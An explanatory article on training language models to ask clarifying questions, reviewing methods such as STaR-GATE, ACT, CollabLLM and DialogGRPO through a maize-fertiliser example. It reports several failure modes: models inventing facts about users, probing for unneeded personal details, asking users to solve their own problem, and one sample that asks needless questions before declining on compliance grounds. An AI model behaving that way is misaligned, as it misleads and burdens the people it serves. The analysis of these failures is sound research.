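Suppose a developer runs two models on 200 invented cases. In the 100 constrained cases, the shop has no urea and the message doesn't mention it. In the 100 controls, the message states that the shop has urea. The results are as follows:

| Model | Questions, constrained | Questions, controls | Successes, constrained | Successes, controls | Total questions | Total successes |
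|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100 | 100 | 88 | 97 | 200 | 185 |
| Asks selectively | 80 | 5 | 78 | 97 | 85 | 175 |

By successes alone, the model that always asks is better. By needless questions, it is far worse, because it asked about all the controls while the selective model asked about 5% of them. To combine the two, the developer has to decide how much of a success one question costs. If that cost is *c*, then

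score = successes − *c* × questions.

The first model scores 185 − 200*c* and the second scores 175 − 85*c*. The selective model wins if

175 − 85*c* > 185 − 200*c*,

which simplifies to 115*c* > 10, or *c* > 0.087. The model that always asks needs 115 extra questions to gain ten extra successes, or between 11 and 12 questions for each. If users would accept that many extra questions to avoid one piece of useless advice, the developer should prefer the model that always asks.

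In the earlier maize example, asking a question lowered the payoff by 0.5. When the shop had no urea, recommending manure was worth 6 and a wasted trip was worth −2, so a success was worth 8 more than a failure. That makes *c* 0.5/8, or about 0.06, and the model that always asks would score higher. If the farmer paid for each message and a question lowered the payoff by 1 instead, *c* would be 0.125 and the selective model would score higher.

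The result also depends on how common the constraint is. The test has as many constrained cases as controls, but in real use perhaps only one request in ten would have a hidden constraint. In 1,000 requests with that mix, and with the same rates of asking and success, the first model would ask 1,000 questions and the second 125, but the first would have only ten more successes. The second, more selective model would therefore score higher if the penalty for each question were more than about 0.011 of a success. Developers should publish the results for constrained cases and controls separately so that anyone can recalculate the score for districts where shops are often or rarely empty.

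Two hundred cases may be too few to tell these models apart. Their success rates differ by 5 percentage points, and if the results came from two independent sets of cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 11. The true break-even cost could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.19. Both models ran on the same cases, which usually narrows the range, but to know by how much, the developer would need to see how often one model succeeded where the other failed.

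## Training a model to ask

A developer can prompt a model to ask more questions, but Zhang and colleagues found on VagueBench that one model prompted this way asked them about as often when a request was complete as when it was vague. Training can do better because it can reward helpful questions and penalise unhelpful ones. It first has to overcome the habit of answering without asking, which earlier training has probably encouraged.

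### Why ordinary training discourages questions

During post-training, human raters usually rank several candidates for the assistant's next reply. A *reward model* learns to predict these rankings, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Because raters don't see how the conversation would continue after that reply, a question can look less helpful than a full answer, as it did beside the fertiliser plan. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that raters therefore favour complete answers that assume too much, and other studies offer some support for this.

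In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues compare two replies to a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. The first reply contained code that also converted the text to lowercase and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The second was a question about what the user wanted. A language model rated the first reply more helpful, but that conversation ended with a faulty program, while the other ended with a program that passed every test. This is a single example, and the judge was a model rather than a person.

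*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which models asked fewer follow-up questions as preference training went on. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise ambiguous questions but still answer them directly, typically more than 95% of the time. This finding fits a learned habit of answering better than an inability to recognise ambiguity, but it doesn't show which stage of training produced the habit.

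### Judging a reply by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi propose letting raters answer the model's question and see its next reply before they choose. Several raters with different needs do this for the same request, and the reply that satisfies the most raters wins. A tie goes to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

Suppose four farmers send the same message about yellowing maize, and only two of them can buy urea. Recommending urea without asking anything helps those two. Asking what the shop stocks lets the assistant help all four, so asking is the better response. If the assistant instead asks which variety they planted and then recommends urea anyway, it still helps only two, and the direct answer is preferred when the results are equal.

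The researchers tested the idea on factual questions from AmbigQA, with language models playing the raters. They first taught three small models to ask questions by example. They then trained each model further on rankings of its own questions. In one version, the rankings came from a reward model that had learned from more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. In the other, they depended on whether the final answers were right. The table shows how well the final answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100:

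| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Plus rankings by the single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Plus rankings by the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-reply reward model was evidently poor at telling useful questions from useless ones. Every candidate in this comparison was a question, so it doesn't show that the model would score answers higher than questions. The simulated users knew the correct answer. The researchers discarded replies that stated it, but the remaining replies could still contain hints. Those hints may be why scores also rose on questions with only one correct answer, where there was little to clarify.

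Another version could choose between asking and answering, but it learned much less about when to ask than about what to ask. With Llama 2, its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same rate of asking.

### Two methods from 2024

STaR-GATE rewards questions that make a good final answer more likely. It works in a loop:

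1. GPT-4 reads a task and an invented description of a user, then writes an ideal answer for that person.
2. The model in training sees only the task. It holds ten practice conversations with another model that plays the user, and asks one to three questions in each.
3. The program keeps the conversation that makes the ideal answer most probable, and trains the model on its questions and on an answer that the model wrote itself.

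After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. When other models played the user, the best results were 65% and 62%. Every practice conversation contained a question, so the model got no practice at recognising complete requests.

Andukuri and colleagues also found two ways for this training to fail. When they trained the model only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal answers instead of its own, it began to invent facts about users, because those answers contained details that hadn't come up in the conversation. An AI farm adviser trained on expert advice written with full knowledge of each farm could likewise learn to assume facts it hasn't been given, such as what the local shop sells.

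The other method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), focuses on the choice between asking and answering. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, started from conversations labelled to show whether the assistant should ask or answer. They paired each correct reply with a reply of the wrong kind, written by another model. During training, the model also writes its own reply. If it answers when it should ask, that reply becomes the bad example. If it rightly asks, a simulated user responds and the conversation continues to a final answer. Whether the model's reply becomes the good or bad example depends on that answer.

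In one test, a user asked for a company's total liabilities, and the table listed figures for 2018 and 2019. A model trained by imitation gave the 2019 figure. The ACT model asked which year the user meant, then correctly gave the 2018 figure.

With only 50 training conversations about financial tables, ACT scored 82.2 for choosing correctly between asking and answering, compared with 69.0 for imitation. For answers that followed a question, ACT scored 57.2 and imitation scored 43.5, but ACT's score was only 50.1 when the researchers left out the simulated continuation. ACT was less consistent on questions about reading passages, where simpler methods sometimes chose better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the labels as objective, and that wrong labels could teach a model to ask needlessly.

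### Rewards for whole conversations and hidden facts

CollabLLM extends the reward to several later turns. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the program scores the result:

reward = task success − length penalty + engagement.

A second model scores engagement, and the penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. Each reply's reward is the average over several simulated continuations of the conversation. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B solved 16.5% of difficult maths problems in conversation, compared with 11.0% before training and 12.5% with a prompt that encouraged questions.

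Wu, Galley and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people who were writing documents. Participants took 10.4% less time with it than with the untrained model, and 15.6% less than with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. This is better evidence than a simulated conversation can give. However, some participants complained that CollabLLM asked them to repeat information.

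The training caused some over-asking. On a set of questions about reading passages, the model asked for clarification on 28% of the unambiguous ones, up from about 10% before training. It also asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. The researchers took writing tasks that professionals had described and hid the procedure and the requirements for the finished document from the model. A question earned 1 if the simulated user needed any hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise. The researchers did not score the final document during training because long texts are hard to grade and useful questions are rare at first.

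GPT-4o wrote all the finished documents, which met 65% of the hidden requirements when the trained model asked the questions and 50% when the untrained model did. Three raters also compared 30 pairs of questions from the trained model and OpenAI's o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%. But their instructions were to favour questions that would inspire ideas in a brainstorming session, which is a poor standard for judging questions meant to find out what a shop sells.

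The reward also encourages questions that ask users to solve the problem they brought. For a teacher who wanted a maths plan, one of the trained model's sample questions began, "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", which was what the teacher needed help with. Because the hidden text included the expert's procedure, asking the user for that procedure could earn the maximum score. A farm adviser trained with this reward could learn to ask the farmer how to treat yellow maize.

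Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask broad questions before specific ones. They started with profiles of film preferences and had a language model write questions that would reveal each fact in a profile. They then removed the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, and trained the model to ask the question that would restore the missing fact. It learned to ask about genres before directors, and about directors before special effects.

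After up to ten questions, the overlap between the rebuilt profile and the original rose from 0.40 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. The study used only film profiles and simulated users, and didn't test whether the recommendations improved. It also treated a complete profile as the goal, whereas a farmer with a dying crop needs the assistant to ask first about the fact most likely to change its advice.

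Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate rewards for what to ask and when to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, compares how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply:

gain = log *p*(correct answer, with the reply) − log *p*(correct answer, without it).

If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.10, while a vague question that leaves it at 0.2 has a gain of zero. A further reward or penalty depends on whether the request was labeled ambiguous. Across three sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the strongest rival method, which used a larger model.

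### How DialogGRPO compares questions

Zhang and colleagues developed DialogGRPO along with VagueBench. DialogGRPO prepares all its practice conversations in advance, so it doesn't have to run a simulated user while the model learns. A farmer's complete request might mention her shop's stock, her budget and her maize variety, and the vague version would leave out all three.

The program first builds a graph of *dialogue states*. Each state is the set of facts the assistant has learned so far, and the starting state contains only the facts in the vague request. At each state, a strong model that can see the missing facts proposes several questions. A simulated user answers them, and each answer that reveals something new leads to another state. Asking about stock and then budget yields the same facts as asking in the reverse order, so the program merges the resulting states. A path ends when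 the assistant has every fact, when another model judges that the assistant has enough information, or when the conversation reaches a length limit.

The program then gives each question a reward with two parts. The immediate part grows with the number of new facts, up to a limit. The later part is the average result of several sampled continuations of the conversation. Each result is the final coverage score minus a small penalty for every question. The coverage score measures how well the assistant's knowledge matches the complete request.

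Finally, the program compares the questions available at the same state. Each question's *advantage* is

(its reward − the average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the rewards.

With invented rewards, three questions to the farmer might compare as follows:

| Question | Immediate reward | Later value | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which fertilisers does your shop have, and how much can you spend? | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | +1.22 |
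| How much can you spend? | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Which variety did you plant? | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.22 |

The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is √((0.3² + 0² + 0.3²)/3), or about 0.245, so the best question's advantage is 0.3/0.245 = 1.22. The model then learns to imitate all three questions, weighting a question with advantage *A* by exp(*A*/*β*). A smaller *β* makes the differences between the weights larger. If *β* is 1, the weights are about 3.4, 1 and 0.3, so the best question counts nearly 12 times as much as the worst.

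### What DialogGRPO achieved

The table compares Qwen3.5-27B before training, after imitating the best paths through the graph, and after DialogGRPO. Asking rates are percentages, and coverage here measures the final answer.

| Measure | Before | Imitation | DialogGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, intent-vague requests | 1.6 | 82.0 | 88.4 |
| Asked, fully vague requests | 2.0 | 85.6 | 91.2 |
| Asked, complete requests | 1.6 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
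| Coverage, intent-vague | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Coverage, fully vague | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Coverage, complete | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

After training, the model asked questions in response to 88% to 91% of vague requests and only 5.2% of complete ones. No prompt made a model nearly this selective. Most of the improvement came from imitating good conversations, and comparing questions added a few points.

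Zhang and colleagues argue that this comparison keeps the rate of questions low on complete requests because it suppresses asking when no question would reveal much. The formula doesn't seem to do this by itself, since three equally useless questions would each have an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1, and the model would still imitate them. Imitation alone kept the rate down to 6.4%, so the model probably learned when to stop asking from conversations that ended in an answer.

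Coverage of complete requests rose by 0.16 even though the model asked about very few of them, so training must have improved its answers in some other way. Coverage of intent-vague requests rose by about the same amount, 0.15, so the questions may have contributed little there. The gain of 0.29 on fully vague requests is better evidence that asking helped.

Removing the estimate of later value lowered coverage from 0.64 to 0.58 on intent-vague requests and from 0.67 to 0.60 on fully vague ones, but barely changed how many facts the model learned per turn. Removing the immediate reward mainly affected intent-vague requests, where facts per turn fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and coverage fell to 0.60. The estimate of later value therefore seems to help the model ask about facts that matter to the final answer, while the immediate reward seems to help it learn more from each question.

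The skill transferred only partly to other datasets. On AmbigQA, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on 16.3% of ambiguous questions, up from 1.1%, and a Gemma model with the same training did so on 34.4%. On MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about bookings and similar tasks, Qwen's success rate rose from 11.4% to 24.7% and Gemma's from 15.1% to 17.8%. GPT-5.4 reached 39.9% without the training. A developer can't assume that a model that asks good questions about VagueBench requests will also ask good questions about farming.

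### What this training can miss

DialogGRPO could teach a model not to ask about local supply, because VagueBench can hide only facts that somebody wrote down. If the model asks about a shop's stock when the complete request didn't mention it, the program counts a wasted turn and gives the question a reward below the average for that state. Cases built from advice that failed would help in training as well as testing.

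Another risk of training with simulated users is that a model can adapt to their habits. STaR-GATE scored lower with unfamiliar role-players, which suggests that this happens. Montazeralghaem and colleagues found that a better simulated user raised the scores of a questioner that had received no training, so a higher score doesn't always mean better questions. Training conversations should include users who don't know the answer or stop replying, so that the model also practises giving conditional advice.

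These rewards can also encourage a model to collect personal information it doesn't need. One of STaR-GATE's invented users, an astrophysicist called Zara, wants to prepare for a job interview. GPT-4's ideal answer mentions that sailing calms her and that she has been receiving mysterious letters. A question that revealed that she sails would make this answer more likely and earn a reward, though it would hardly help with the interview.

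DialogGRPO has a similar weakness. In one of its sample conversations, a user wanted short-term stocks to buy. The model asked three questions, including whether the user was an individual investor, and then said that compliance limits prevented it from naming any stocks. Nothing in the summary of its answer depended on what kind of investor the user was. The model could have mentioned the limit before asking anything. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers restrict what a model may ask for, audit questions on sensitive subjects and give users a clear way to decline.

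### Rewarding advice that people can carry out

A reward based on coverage measures only how well an answer matches the request. A recommendation that fits the farmer's budget, crop and deadline could score high even if no nearby shop sold the product. Correcting this requires a reward that depends on what happens when somebody tries to follow the advice.

Software tasks come closest to testing whether questions improve the result, because a computer can run the finished code. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tested a model trained to ask about incomplete software requests. Across 250 cases, the model succeeded 36.8% of the time after asking an average of 3.0 questions, which was 88% of the success rate with complete requests. GPT-5 had a comparable success rate but asked an average of 5.1 questions. A simulated user answered from the complete request, so even this test didn't include facts that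 nobody had written down.

For farm advice, the developer would have to contact farmers after they had time to act. An interviewer would ask what they bought and applied, what stopped them if they did nothing, and whether the crop recovered. As in a test, the advice should earn a reward only if it was both feasible and sound. An agronomist would still need to judge whether the advice was sound in some cases, because rain can ruin a crop after good advice and a crop can recover despite bad advice.

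The developer would also need to know whether the question itself made farmers more likely to carry out sound advice. Farmers who answer questions may be more motivated than those who don't, so comparing the two groups could mislead. It is better to choose at random whether the assistant asks about the shop or recommends without asking. Suppose 60% of farmers who are asked carry out sound advice, compared with 45% of those who aren't. The question then adds 15 percentage points, which the developer can weigh against the burden of answering it. The developer would need about 170 farmers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The analysis should include farmers who ignored the question, since losing them is one of its drawbacks.

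That is feasible for a few important questions but far too slow for the thousands of comparisons that training requires. A developer could instead build simulated villages from dealers' stock records and farmers' reported budgets. A check on whether each simulated farmer could buy and use what the assistant recommended would then replace DialogGRPO's coverage score. Follow-up calls to real farmers would show whether the simulation had predicted their difficulties. If farmers kept reporting an obstacle that the simulation left out, such as a dealer who sells only full bags, the developer could add it before the next round of training.
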